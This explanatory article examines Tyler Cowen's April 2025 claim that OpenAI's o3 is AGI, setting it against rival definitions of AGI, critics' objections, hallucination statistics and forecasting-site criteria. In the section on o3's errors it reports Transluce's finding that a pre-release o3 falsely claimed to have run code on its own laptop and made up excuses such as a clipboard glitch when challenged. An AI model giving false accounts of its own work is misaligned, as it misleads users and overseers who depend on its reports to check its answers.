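# Tyler Cowen's April 2025 claim that OpenAI's o3 is AGI, and how it was received

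## What Cowen claimed about o3 in April 2025

On 16 April 2025, OpenAI released an AI model called o3. The same day, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote on his blog, Marginal Revolution, that he thought o3 was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. Several AI companies had said for years that AGI was their goal. Cowen did not formally define AGI, and he expected its arrival to change little in markets or society for some time.

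Cowen is an economics professor at George Mason University and has run Marginal Revolution with Alex Tabarrok for more than twenty years. In *Tyler Cowen*, an interview recorded about a week after the o3 post, the physician Eric Topol introduced him as a polymath with 17 books, a podcast and a philanthropic fund for young talent. Cowen uses AI models heavily. In *Tyler Cowen*, a 2026 podcast from Sana, he said that he does no coding and mostly asks questions, such as where to eat, which concert to go to, and who all the people are in a book about eighteenth-century Persia.

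### o3 and the meanings of AGI

o3 is a reasoning model, which means that OpenAI trained it to work through a problem in a long stretch of intermediate text before answering. OpenAI had previewed it in December 2024. The legal scholars Frazier, Rozenshtein and Salib (2024), in *OpenAI's Latest Model Shows AGI Is Inevitable. Now What?*, pointed to its score of 87.5 percent on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and concluded that AGI was on its way. The model that went on release in April could also use tools while it reasoned. It could search the web, run code, and crop or enlarge an image. Given a question about how a tariff would affect one city, it could look up the city's main employers, read about their suppliers, run a second search where the first had left a gap, and only then write its answer.

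"AGI" is harder to define. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, traces the term to around 2007, when the researcher Ben Goertzel introduced it to contrast with "narrow" AI, such as a program that only plays chess. In the same year, Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg offered a more exact definition, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The classic everyday definition is a system that can do any cognitive task a person can. Helen Toner, who has collected rival definitions, quotes a close variant from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who describes a system that can exhibit "all the cognitive capabilities humans can". OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

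The classic definition excludes a machine that fails at even one mental task people can do. OpenAI's definition allows many gaps, since it covers only "most" work that somebody would pay for, but it requires the system to do that work largely on its own and better than people. A system that answers questions superbly could therefore fail the classic definition by missing one childish puzzle, and fail OpenAI's by never completing a job from start to finish.

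### The post of 16 April

The Marginal Revolution post *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025) is about 130 words long and opens with "I think it is AGI, seriously." Cowen invites readers to put lots of questions to o3 and then ask themselves, "just how much smarter was I expecting AGI to be?" His implied answer is "not much." He leaves the judgment to each reader, who compares o3 with their own earlier idea of AGI rather than with a list of tasks or a human's performance.

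Cowen also thinks AGI, "however you define it", is "not much of a social event per se", because people will take a long time to learn to use it properly. "However you define it" is a bold phrase, because under OpenAI's definition AGI would outperform people at most paid work. It is hard to see how that could happen without much social effect, unless by "per se" Cowen means only that the day of arrival would be quiet. An anecdote he told on the technology talk show TBPN two days earlier gives some idea of the indifference he had in mind. He had recently used the term "AGI" with five well-known people at a prestigious New York event, and none of them recognised it, according to TBPN Digest's *Tyler Cowen* (2025), an automated summary of the interview.

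Cowen did not expect securities prices to move significantly, because he thought investors had already priced in rapid progress in AI and doubted that they cared about 16 April as a date. According to TBPN Digest's summary of an interview, he had also argued that share prices did not reflect the danger to makers of mid-tier software, many of whom he expected AI to devastate within five years. The two positions are compatible if the post is about the market as a whole and the interview about one part of it, but then "priced in" does not hold for every sector.

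Cowen's only comment on benchmarks, the standard tests that score a model's answers to a fixed set of questions, is "Benchmarks, benchmarks, blah blah blah." Instead of citing them, he jokes, "Maybe AGI is like porn — I know it when I see it," and adds that he has seen it. The phrase comes from US Supreme Court Justice Potter Stewart, who in 1964 declined to define hard-core pornography but said that he knew it when he saw it, and that the film before the court was not it. Cowen uses the line for a positive verdict, which is easier to attack when it comes without criteria. By the next day, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2025) had called the argument "half-assed" in *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy*.

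### The follow-up of 17 April

Cowen returned to the subject in the Marginal Revolution post *A note on o3 and AGI* (2025), which the blogger behind New Savanna's *AGI, really?* (2025) quoted and answered on 17 April. The new post begins, "Basically it wipes the floor with the humans, pretty much across the board." This time he gave examples of what to ask:

- why the prose of the Chilean novelist Roberto Bolaño is so electrifying, a question he took from someone he calls only Nabeel;
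- why early works by the Futurist painter David Burliuk sell for more than late ones;
- how President Trump's trade policy will affect Knoxville, Tennessee.

Cowen wrote that human experts struggle to do as well on these, and he mentioned that he had talked to the man at the centre of the Burliuk market.

These are good questions for showing what o3 could do. Each draws on more than one field (the Burliuk question needs some art history and some economics), and few people would have an answer ready. All three call for about a page of informed prose and have no answer key, so the reader has to judge the quality of the answer. None requires o3 to work on a task for days or take any action. Cowen judged the answers himself. He is well placed to assess one about tariffs and has at least looked into the Burliuk market, but he did not report a blind comparison of o3's answers with an expert's.

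Cowen conceded in the post that o3 does not get everything right and that people can trick it, "typically with quite simple (for humans) questions". Those failures would disqualify o3 under the classic definition, because the word "any" rules out a system that cannot answer simple questions people can. Cowen did not treat this as a problem because he was no longer insisting on the term: "I don't mind if you don't want to call it AGI." He wanted readers to admit that o3 beats people on "a vast array of topics and methods".

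### The argument in premises

Cowen never laid out his reasoning in steps, but the post of 16 April contains an argument that can take this form:

1. People can recognise AGI by using a system, without fixed criteria.
2. The standard for recognising it is how smart one had expected AGI to be.
3. o3 is at least that smart.
4. Therefore o3 is AGI.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, so the dispute is about them.

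People can recognize many things that nobody can define, such as a face or a style of painting, and others can usually confirm that they got it right. AGI could be recognized this way only if questioning a system for a while revealed whatever makes it general, and if competent users agreed fairly often about what they had seen. Questioning reveals knowledge and quickness, but it is a poor way to find out whether a system can run a project unattended, which is central to OpenAI's definition. Someone who asks only interesting questions may also never ask the simple ones that the model gets wrong.

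The appeal to expectation has a different weakness. If a machine is as smart as someone expected AGI to be, that shows it is AGI only if the expectation was right, and expectations differed widely. A reader who had pictured a very good reference librarian will say o3 is AGI, while one who had pictured a tireless colleague or a machine that could run a laboratory will disagree, and nothing in the post gives either of them a reason to change their mind. Asking "how much smarter" also assumes that AGI is a certain level of smartness, which leaves out autonomy and reliability. Still, the appeal has a serious purpose. It holds people to what they would have said beforehand, which guards against moving the goalposts, the habit of demanding more from AI each time a model meets the last demand.

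Cowen had used a version of this test a year earlier, with a different model. In the Marginal Revolution post *Claude 3 Opus and AGI* (2024), written in March 2024 about a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, he called AGI poorly defined and suggested pushing the word "general" out of the centre of the debate. A machine that cannot dribble a basketball is not general, he argued, and to reply that dribbling doesn't matter is to beg the question. He then proposed a "historical" definition. If people had seen Claude 3 Opus five years before, would they have thought they had AGI? He believed they would, and wrote, "In that sense we have AGI right now." (He closed by mock-retracting the whole thing, on the ground that people in 2019 were easily impressed.)

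In 2024 Cowen judged AGI by what people in general would have thought in 2019, and in 2025 by what each reader had expected, but the two tests are similar. If the earlier test is sound, AGI had existed for at least thirteen months when o3 came out, and there is no particular reason to call 16 April 2025 the day it arrived. A remark in the earlier post also weakens the later one. Cowen wrote that people's stances on AGI reveal more about "the temperaments of the commentators" than about what the machine can do. He was thinking of doomsters and sceptics, but a test based on one's own expectations gives temperament even more influence, including among enthusiasts.

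The remaining premise is that o3 was as smart as people had expected AGI to be. The second post supports a different claim, that o3 beats people at answering questions on a vast array of topics. Anyone can check this by collecting questions, getting answers from o3 and from experts, and having a third party mark them. But the claim neither implies that o3 is AGI nor follows from o3 being AGI. A system could outdo every expert at written answers and be helpless at ordinary work that involves no questions. A system could also match an average person at every mental task, which would satisfy the classic definition of AGI, and still lose to specialists. The second post therefore makes the comparative claim more plausible but adds little support for the claim that o3 is AGI.

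### What Cowen has said since

When Topol read the first post back to him about a week later, Cowen gave the definition it had lacked. "One of the original definitions", he said, was that AGI would "beat most experts most of the time on most matters". He put the level at 90 percent or above and added, "we're there." He did not say whether the 90 percent referred to experts, occasions or subjects. He acknowledged that complaints that o3 hallucinates (states falsehoods as fact) or plays tic-tac-toe badly were "not irrelevant", but he saw them as part of a habit of shifting the goalposts.

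He also proposed a test in which someone writes 20 questions, a person with a PhD and o3 both answer them, and someone else grades the papers. Only then, he suggested, should people form an opinion. This test is in effect a small benchmark, and it is much more disciplined than knowing AGI on sight because the grader isn't one of the contestants. Cowen gave no results from such a test beyond his own experience that o3 beat him at economics.

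It seems doubtful that this definition is the "original" one. Goertzel's contrast with narrow AI and Hutter and Legg's formula are about breadth, and neither requires a system to beat experts. The most similar written definition is probably the one in "Levels of AGI", a 2023 Google DeepMind paper that, as Todd explains, rates systems on both how many tasks they can do and how well they do them. Beating most experts on most matters is still a real standard that allows occasional failures, and it fits the follow-up post much better than the first.

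Cowen returned to the point on 15 July on TBPN, a show that streams every weekday (TBPN, 2025). According to an automated summary of the interview, another of TBPN Digest's *Tyler Cowen* (2025) pages, he said AGI was already here "by the original definition", meaning that it passes the Turing test and matches experts on intellectual tasks. A machine passes the Turing test when people who converse with it in writing cannot tell it from a person. The part about experts agrees with what Cowen told Topol in April, except that "matching" is weaker than "beating". The Turing test is a new element, since in April only Topol raised it, and he dismissed it. The summary's wording should be read with caution, because it puts Cowen's estimate of AI's boost to growth at half a percentage point per quarter, whereas he told Sana that annual American growth would rise from 2 percent to 2.5. His own description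 to Topol of a system that beats most experts on most matters is a better guide to what he meant by "original".

After that, the label fades from Cowen's public remarks. In his August Marginal Revolution post *GPT-5, a short and enthusiastic review* (2025), he wrote that OpenAI's next major model did "much better than o3" on the topics that interest him, and he praised its accuracy on the cuisine of northern Ghana. He did not mention AGI, although a stronger model should pass his April test more easily than o3 did. In the 2026 interview with Sana, he said that within two or three minutes of getting early access to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, he had thought, "Okay, it's here." He meant the AI revolution he had predicted in a 2013 book, not AGI, but he reached that judgment in much the same way as his verdict on o3.

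By July 2026 he was again sceptical of the concept. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind, Cowen (2026) said he was not convinced AGI was well-defined, though he was "completely willing to accept" that very powerful AI exists. He called it "a continuum rather than a discrete point". This was a return to his position of March 2024, and it is hard to reconcile with an AGI day, since on a continuum there is no particular day when AGI arrives. He did not mention the o3 claim in the talk.

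Twelve days later, in TBPN's *Tyler Cowen Doesn't Think America Should Ban Chinese AI Models* (2026), a host asked Cowen whether anything had changed his view that AI was real and the economy would still grow much as before. He said he was seeing a lot of confirmation. Many people had told him that if they had imagined having a model like Anthropic's Fable 5, they would have expected a totally different world. "And it's not," he said. He did not say whether AGI had arrived. The people he described had expected such a capable model to change the world, and anyone who applies the April 2025 test with that expectation will conclude that AGI has not arrived. Cowen instead concludes that a machine can be as smart as people hoped while the world stays much the same.

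## Objections to the claim, and the dispute over o3's errors

Along with insults, Marcus made two serious complaints about Cowen's post of 16 April. He objected that Cowen had ignored every existing definition of AGI, including those of the researchers who coined the term, and had not explained why o3 met his standard when earlier models did not. Marcus wrote that it would have been fine for Cowen to consider the classic definition and argue against it.

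The complaint about definitions weakened about a week later, when Cowen gave Topol a definition that contradicted no settled usage. The complaint about earlier models is harder to answer, because Claude 3 Opus had passed his own "historical" test a year before. The examples don't help him much either. A reader commenting on Zvi Mowshowitz's *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You* (2025), a long review of the model, thought the answers about Bolaño and Burliuk were not much better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet or even GPT-4 could have managed at launch. Only the Knoxville question seemed beyond those models, because it needed a web search.

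### A leap in tool use

Mowshowitz, who writes a blog about AI, also thought the tools mattered most. He described o3 as "a modestly more intelligent model" with better access to tools and better judgement about when to use them. One user he quoted, Mena Fleischman, said o3 felt like o1, OpenAI's previous reasoning model, with three to ten Google results' worth of relevant information added to every prompt. The mathematician Daniel Litt tried o3 on advanced problems. By Mowshowitz's account, it was excellent when it had the right tool, but it disappointed and hallucinated a lot when it had to reason without one. Mowshowitz called o3 "obviously not AGI" and a much more useful version of what people already had in *Is o3 AGI?*, an episode of Nathan Labenz's podcast Cognitive Revolution.

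This may not count against Cowen. Definitions of AGI mostly concern what a system can do, and nobody marks down a scholar for using a library. Tool use should, if anything, count heavily in a system's favor under OpenAI's definition, which is about doing paid work. The objection is stronger against Cowen's wording than against his conclusion, since he had asked readers how much *smarter* they had expected AGI to be.

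Mowshowitz also doubted that Cowen's questions were hard. He told Labenz that he had never heard of Burliuk but could guess why the early paintings cost more. Artists who don't keep reinventing themselves tend to be most original at the start, he reasoned, and collectors now pay far more for the best or first of a kind than for the next best. A comic book graded 9.8, for example, costs much more than one graded 9.6. He also reasoned that Knoxville's manufacturers, like manufacturers everywhere, import things, so tariffs would hurt them. o3 had added the local details, which Mowshowitz likened to an intern's briefing for a congressman. He thought Cowen loved detail and had found a program very good at gathering it, whereas he himself looks for the logic of a subject and forgets the rest.

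A reasonable reply is that an explanation from general principles is a guess until somebody checks the particulars, and Burliuk's early work could have been more expensive for a different reason. Mowshowitz also granted that o3 does "wipe the floor" with people if one wants detailed answers on demand. But he rejected Cowen's phrase "across the board" because Cowen had chosen the kind of task on which to compare them.

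David Khoo, in a comment that Mowshowitz reprinted, compared Cowen to the chess champion Garry Kasparov after his loss to IBM's Deep Blue. Khoo wrote that a computer had overtaken Cowen in the narrow areas where he thought himself strong, and that this is completely different from *general* intelligence. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while o3 could discuss Chilean prose, find bugs in a program and work out where someone had taken a photograph. Still, Cowen's evidence covers many subjects but only one activity, answering questions in writing. His critic's objection holds if "general" means able to do many kinds of things, but mostly fails if it means knowing about many kinds of things.

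### What Peter Voss meant by AGI

According to TBPN Digest, Cowen appealed to "the original definition" of AGI. Peter Voss is one of the few people who can say from memory what that definition was. In *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, Voss and Jovanović (2023) write that Voss, Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg coined the term in 2002 as the title for a book. The book appeared in 2007, which is the date Todd gives for the term. Voss and Jovanović describe AGI as "(semi-)autonomous, adaptive computer systems with the general cognitive capabilities typical for humans".

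The important word for Voss is "adaptive". His requirements include learning autonomously, incrementally and in real time, forming new concepts, unlearning what is out of date, and monitoring its own thinking. They leave out physical dexterity, since Voss and Jovanović require human-level cognition but not a human-level body. A machine that cannot dribble a basketball, as in Cowen's 2024 joke, could therefore still meet their definition. They thought it extremely unlikely that language models would grow into AGI with minor enhancements, in part because they acquire almost all their knowledge in training and do not keep learning from experience. Voss and Jovanović even expected early AGI systems to do very poorly on professional admission tests, and if they are right, expert-level answers are weak evidence of AGI.

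The paper is twenty months older than o3, but web search does not remove the difficulty, because it gives the model new information only for the length of a conversation and does not change the model itself. Vladimir Fedosov, an early user whom Mowshowitz quoted, complained that o3 could not learn the many unfamiliar concepts in a private company's environment. It also scored only about 3 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar visual puzzles on which people average 60 percent, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* on the Effective Altruism Forum.

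Voss later proposed his own test in Boom Room's interview *The Man Who Named AGI Says We're Doing AI Wrong*. He said that a system is AGI if it can learn and carry out a novel task as easily as a human can. His example was a new call centre employee who reads the manuals, listens to some calls, starts answering the phone, and knows when to fetch a supervisor. He said current language models fall "dramatically short" of that.

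Voss has a commercial interest in the dispute because his company is building an alternative to language models. He also gave the best argument against treating his definition as binding. He told the interviewers that words have no ideal meaning to discover, only uses that depend on context, and that language models are clearly intelligent "in some sense". Cowen may therefore use "AGI" differently, but he would have a much harder time calling his usage the original one. According to Voss, the original idea was about learning new tasks, and none of Cowen's questions tests that.

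### Jagged AGI and other favourable views

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, was more sympathetic. He wrote in a comment on Cowen's post that if o3 is not good enough to be AGI, people may have to wait for artificial superintelligence, because no AI will outperform all humans at all tasks before then. He suggested that until then there is "Jagged AGI", which is superhuman at some things and subhuman at others.

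Mollick (2025), in *On Jagged AGI*, gave one example of o3 succeeding and one of it failing. In a single prompt, he asked it to invent 20 slogans for a mail-order cheese shop, choose the best, write a financial and marketing plan, design a logo and build a mock website. It did all this in under two minutes. He also gave it a riddle that asks how it is possible that a boy arrives at a hospital after a car accident and the surgeon says, "I can operate on this boy!" o3 insisted that the surgeon was the boy's mother. That is the answer to a famous older riddle, in which the surgeon *cannot* operate because the boy is her son. The new version contains no puzzle. Some of Mollick's readers admitted that they had taken "can" for a typo, so people may make a similar mistake.

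His argument about waiting for superintelligence has a gap, because the classic definition of AGI requires a machine only to do what a person can. One person who replied to Mowshowitz had beaten o3 at the children's game Connect Four, and said he had himself lost to his six-year-old nephew. A machine could play as well as the nephew and still be far from superintelligence.

"Jagged AGI" is still a good description, and even sceptics can accept most of it. Marcus said it was what he had long meant by "pointillistic". He argues that a language model does well when a prompt is close to something in its training data and often fails when the prompt differs subtly. That fits the surgeon riddle very well, but it fits the cheese shop less well, unless the training data included many similar examples. Marcus and Mollick agree that o3 is uneven, but Marcus thinks this disqualifies it as AGI, while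 Mollick would still call it AGI with the qualifier "jagged".

Mollick wrote in his essay, "I really don't know" whether o3 is AGI. When a reader of his newsletter, One Useful Thing, objected that o3 plainly failed OpenAI's definition, someone who appears to be Mollick replied that the definition was "a very high bar" and that today's AI would have a serious impact even if it never improved. Another reader pointed out that the locomotive had a real impact too. By March 2026, according to Blockchain.News' *AGI Debate Rekindled* (2026), Mollick had proposed declaring o3 to have been AGI, both to end the argument and to make the point that AGI does not transform anything by itself.

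Labenz tried to defend Cowen's test by applying it to an earlier date. On Cognitive Revolution, he asked Mowshowitz how many years ago he would have looked at o3 and said that it had to be AGI. Without answering directly, Mowshowitz said he would have been astonished by o3 two years earlier, and certainly four, but that being astonished is "very different from saying it's an AGI". He took AGI to mean something one could plug in anywhere to do all the cognitive work. The distinction is a good one, and it also applies to Cowen's 2024 test. A person's surprise reflects how fast the technology has moved since they last looked, and people in 2019 might have been just as startled by a system that could do half of what they meant by AGI.

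Labenz also took the claim seriously because of a result from another system, Google's AI co-scientist, which was built on Gemini 2. It had run for a couple of days on an open question about drug-resistant bacteria, and its top hypothesis matched one that scientists had confirmed by experiment but not yet published. Labenz found it hard to see how AI was not already tipping into something like a data centre full of geniuses. Mowshowitz agreed that people were getting too little out of the models they had, but pointed out that the system still needed humans to run experiments.

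OpenAI employees praised o3. Chelsea Sierra Voss wrote, "Tyler's right, o3 is pretty remarkable", and called it a step change in both intelligence and ease of use. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said the new models felt "incredibly smart". Aidan McLaughlin, like Cowen, told people to ignore the benchmarks, but like Mowshowitz he singled out tool use. In the remarks that Mowshowitz collected, no OpenAI employee said that o3 is AGI. Voss came closest with "Tyler's right", but went on to praise o3 as a product and joked in the same post about perpetually shilling for it.

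### How often o3 was wrong, and how

Cowen had conceded that o3 made simple mistakes. These rule it out as AGI under the classic definition, but not under the one he gave Topol, which depends on the number and kind of errors. The results below are for o3, a 2025 model that OpenAI has since retired. Current models are more reliable but still sometimes state falsehoods confidently, and in May 2026 Marcus (2026) sarcastically congratulated AGI on its first "hallucination-free year".

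Colin Fraser, a persistent critic of language models, tested o3 on adding numbers that were 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 or 100 digits long. He set ten random problems for each of the 49 pairings of lengths, 490 in all, and o3 got 87 percent right. Marcus described these as sums of "largish two digit integers", which makes the result sound far worse than it was. The sums have about 80 columns on average, so if slips occur independently, o3 made roughly one slip in every 600 columns. Few people could match that in their heads, and many would struggle on paper. A short program would get every sum right, and Mowshowitz wondered why o3 had not written one in Python. If o3 had access to Python, its errors reflect poor judgement about when to use it more than poor arithmetic.

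Labenz found something similar with tic-tac-toe. He started games with X and O in adjacent corners and asked for the next move, and o3 succeeded in one of three attempts. That time, it first chose the wrong square, then listed all the winning moves after writing programs to analyse the position, which an adult programmer would not have needed to do.

OpenAI published hallucination figures for o3 in its system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. The figures come from SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand factual questions with short answers, and PersonQA, a set of questions on public facts about people.

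| Test | Result | o3 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Correct | 49% | 47% |
| SimpleQA | Hallucinated | 51% | 44% |
| PersonQA | Correct | 59% | 47% |
| PersonQA | Hallucinated | 33% | 16% |

Labenz told his listeners that o3 hallucinated twice as often as its predecessor, o1, which is true on PersonQA but not on SimpleQA. OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, including more true ones and more false ones. The PersonQA results support this. If the accuracy and hallucination rates are both shares of all the questions, o1 left about 37 percent unanswered and o3 only 8 percent. For every hundred questions, o3 gave 12 more right answers than o1 and 17 more wrong ones.

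Whether that is progress depends on how much wrong answers matter. A grader who gives a mark for each right answer and takes nothing off for wrong ones will prefer o3, and Cowen's proposed contest between o3 and a person with a PhD could easily be scored that way. Someone who has to act on the answers may prefer o1, which was right on about 75 percent of the questions it answered, compared with about 64 percent for o3. OpenAI gave no human scores for comparison, so the table doesn't show whether o3 beats experts, though a good expert would often say "I don't know".

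The research company Transluce found that a pre-release version of o3 falsely claimed to have run code, although it had no tools. Transluce used human testers and AI agents to generate more than a thousand conversations with the model, then searched the transcripts for surprising behaviour. In 71 transcripts, o3 claimed to have run code on its own laptop, "outside of ChatGPT", and Transluce counted 352 instances of detailed justifications for code it had supposedly run. One user asked for a random prime number, and o3 gave a number divisible by 3. When challenged, it said that it had mistyped the real prime, then that it had lost the original through a clipboard glitch.

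These counts do not give a rate for ordinary use, because Transluce was searching for failures and the released o3, unlike the version tested, could run code. Transluce also found the problem in the earlier models o1 and o3-mini, and found it more often in the o-series than in OpenAI's GPT models. It suggested that training which rewards only correct final answers may encourage blind guessing. When Cowen conceded that o3 makes errors, he mentioned wrong answers and trick questions, not false accounts of the model's own work. A reader who relied on such an account to check an answer would be worse off than one who had no account.

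One of Cowen's own examples contained a more ordinary error. The reader who had compared o3 with older models checked a source cited in o3's answer about Burliuk. o3 had written that people reportedly used some of his early canvases to patch chicken coops at a dacha outside Kyiv, but the linked page says only that tenants at a country dacha let chickens damage the paintings. The mistake is tiny and doesn't affect the explanation of the prices. But Cowen had offered the answer as proof of o3's superiority, and vivid details like this one are what make such an answer impressive. The reader said that a smart researcher is valuable because you can trust them, and that o3 was not there yet.

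Mowshowitz had expected to handle o3's hallucinations well, but he soon wrote in a follow-up, *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, that he had not appreciated the scope of the problem when he reviewed the model. Hallucinations are a problem for any test that consists of asking o3 lots of questions and seeing how smart it seems, because a false detail can make an answer seem smarter until somebody looks it up.

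## How o3 compares with written criteria, and what forecasters expected

Whoever writes a forecasting question about AGI specifies in advance what will count as AGI, because forecasters would give different answers if asked how smart a system seems. These conditions are called resolution criteria, and the question stays open until a system meets them. Metaculus, a forecasting website that anyone can join, has two such questions, with about 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters. For each question, it combines the predictions into a median, the date by which the community as a whole thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived.

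The choice of conditions can move the date by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a large survey of experts. Their median date for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that does every task better or more cheaply than people, was 2047. Their median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, partly because automation also requires firms to adopt the technology.

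### o3 and the two Metaculus questions

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) has easier criteria than its *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). The four tasks in the first question are supposed to be easy for a typical college-educated person, while those in the second need only be possible for "at least some humans".

| Question | What the system must do | o3 |
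|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Untested |
| Weakly general | Score 90% or more on a robust set of Winograd schemas | Untested |
| Weakly general | Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | Untested |
| Weakly general | Learn the game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms in under 100 hours of play | Untested |
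| General | Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | Untested |
| General | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent, from instructions | Unmet |
| General | Average at least 90% on MMLU | Met |
| General | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS at the first attempt | Untested |

MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and OpenAI reported a score of about 93 percent for o3. Even this pass depends on the version of the question. An older wording, preserved in a copy on the play-money betting site Manifold (*When will the first general AI system be devised*), also required at least 75 percent in every subject. By February 2026, the Metaculus version set a threshold only for the average. OpenAI gave no breakdown by subject for o3, so under the older wording this criterion would be untested too.

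o3 could almost certainly do the school mathematics in the SAT criterion, but it may still fail because the criterion allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data. OpenAI does not disclose what it trains on, but data drawn from much of the web probably includes more than ten. OpenAI also published no o3 score for APPS, a collection of programming problems, or for Winograd schemas, which are short sentences in which only common sense reveals what a pronoun refers to. Winograd schemas were a standard test when Metaculus opened the question in January 2020.

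A Turing test would be harder for o3 than its fluent prose suggests. In the two-hour version, the judges have instructions to ask difficult questions and expose the machine. One easy method is to request something that AI companies train their models to refuse and people would readily answer. o3 also took no audio input. (Its habit of claiming to own a laptop might have helped.)

Montezuma's Revenge is the only one of the eight criteria explicitly about learning. o3 did not change its weights as it played, so it would have had to learn the game from notes or from whatever fitted in a conversation. The assembly task needs a robot, and no one has shown o3 controlling one well enough to build the car. Voss does not require dexterity, so a system could meet his criteria and still fail the assembly task.

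Both questions require a single unified system, not a set of specialised programs joined together. According to the text on Manifold, the system should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on a question-and-answer task or report its progress while it builds the car. o3 mostly fits that description, since one model decides when to use its tools and can talk about what it is doing, although Transluce's findings show that what it says may be false.

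o3 met one criterion, missed one and was never properly tested on the other six, which is weak evidence against Cowen's claim. Manifold's rules also allow the question to be resolved by a "confident credible statement" from the developers that a system meets the criteria, or by a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts. OpenAI made no such statement about o3, and Cowen's claim doesn't count as one because he is not one of the developers. Metaculus resolved as "No" a separate question on whether OpenAI would claim, within 30 days of GPT-5's release, that the model was AGI.

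Passing all eight tests would not have proved Cowen right either. None of them involves weeks of unsupervised work or a new scientific idea, so a system could pass them all and still be useless in most office jobs. *Forecasting AGI* prefers a looser wording, essentially the classic definition of AGI, from the Manifold market *Will we get AGI before 2026?* Traders there put the chance at 5 percent on 10 April 2025, six days before o3 came out.

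### How the forecasts moved

Metaculus's median forecasts had been volatile for years. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported in about 2023 that the median date for weakly general AI had moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in roughly a year. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin (2026) reported that the median date for general AI had slipped from July 2031 to November 2033 during 2025.

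| Date of forecast | Question | Median | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Weakly general | 14 October 2026 | Metaculus |
| 22 February 2025 | General | 4 April 2030 | Metaculus |
| 18 July 2025 | Weakly general | 2 May 2027 | Metaculus |
| 31 August 2025 | Weakly general | 19 April 2027 | Metaculus |
| January 2026 | General | November 2033 | Wiblin |
| 26 February 2026 | General | April 2033 | Metaculus |
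| Spring 2026 | Weakly general | 11 April 2028 | Metaculus |
| July–October 2026 | Weakly general | 3 September 2027 | Metaculus |
| July–October 2026 | General | 8 November 2030 | Metaculus |
| Early December 2026 | General | 15 April 2030 | Metaculus |

Neither question had resolved by the last date shown for it. If forecasters had thought that o3 met the criteria, the medians would have moved to April 2025. In July 2025, the median date for weakly general AI was almost seven months later than it had been early in the year. The forecasts were recorded too far apart to isolate the effect of o3's release, let alone of a blog post. The forecast for general AI had also moved by more than a year between the start of 2025 and 22 February, well before Cowen wrote about o3. He may have changed a few minds, but the medians show no sign of it.

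Much of o3's effect on expectations may have come before April. Wiblin says that o1 and o3 brought expectations forward in late 2024 and early 2025, after OpenAI had previewed o3 but before most people could use it. People hoped that models trained to reason about mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, would also become good at messier tasks. As 2025 went on, they found that such models could not reliably book a flight or organise an event. Wiblin does not mention Cowen's claim when he explains the year's swings. Ryan Greenblatt reached a similar conclusion about progress in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). Counting o3 as part of that year's progress, he thought that fully automating AI research before 2028 would now probably take a trend-breaking advance.

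Expectations changed again when coding agents became much more useful at the end of 2025. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, published in July 2026, Wiblin called his January episode perhaps the worst-timed thing he had ever published and said his own timelines had shortened by about a year. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts, starting almost exactly when o3 came out. Todd found that superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, and only company leaders had mostly been too optimistic.

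Cowen's critics therefore cannot treat the medians as authoritative. Still, although forecasters expected too little progress after April 2025, few seem to think they had also missed the arrival of AGI. In June 2026, AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 32 percent and before 2030 at 55 percent, whereas anyone who agreed with Cowen about o3 would have put both at 100 percent.

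### ARC-AGI-2

The most direct attempt to refute Cowen with a number was a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, which called o3's score of about 3 percent on the puzzle set ARC-AGI-2 "conclusive disconfirmation" of his claim. Each puzzle in the set had been solved by at least two people within two attempts. The score was for o3 at its medium setting. The leaderboard left out runs at the high setting because o3 often returned no answer. On the older ARC-AGI puzzles, the released model scored 53 percent at medium, far below the preview version's score.

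The post treats success on the puzzles as necessary for AGI but not sufficient. If any AGI could solve puzzles that ordinary people can solve, then a system that cannot solve them is not AGI. But a high score might come from a narrow skill gained, for example, by practicing on many similar grids. The post makes the same point with hangman. o4-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released alongside o3, told its opponent that there was no B in "butterfly". That mistake is a good reason to doubt that o4-mini is AGI, but playing hangman well would not show that a model is AGI.

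The logic is sound, but the first premise is open to question. A blind person can't do visual puzzles on a screen but is no less intelligent, so a low score might reflect trouble with the format rather than with reasoning. The premise also depends on the definition of AGI. o3's score is close to decisive under the classic definition and counts heavily under Voss's. But the definition Cowen gave Topol covers only *most* matters, so "conclusive" is too strong there, because an AGI could still fail at one kind of puzzle.

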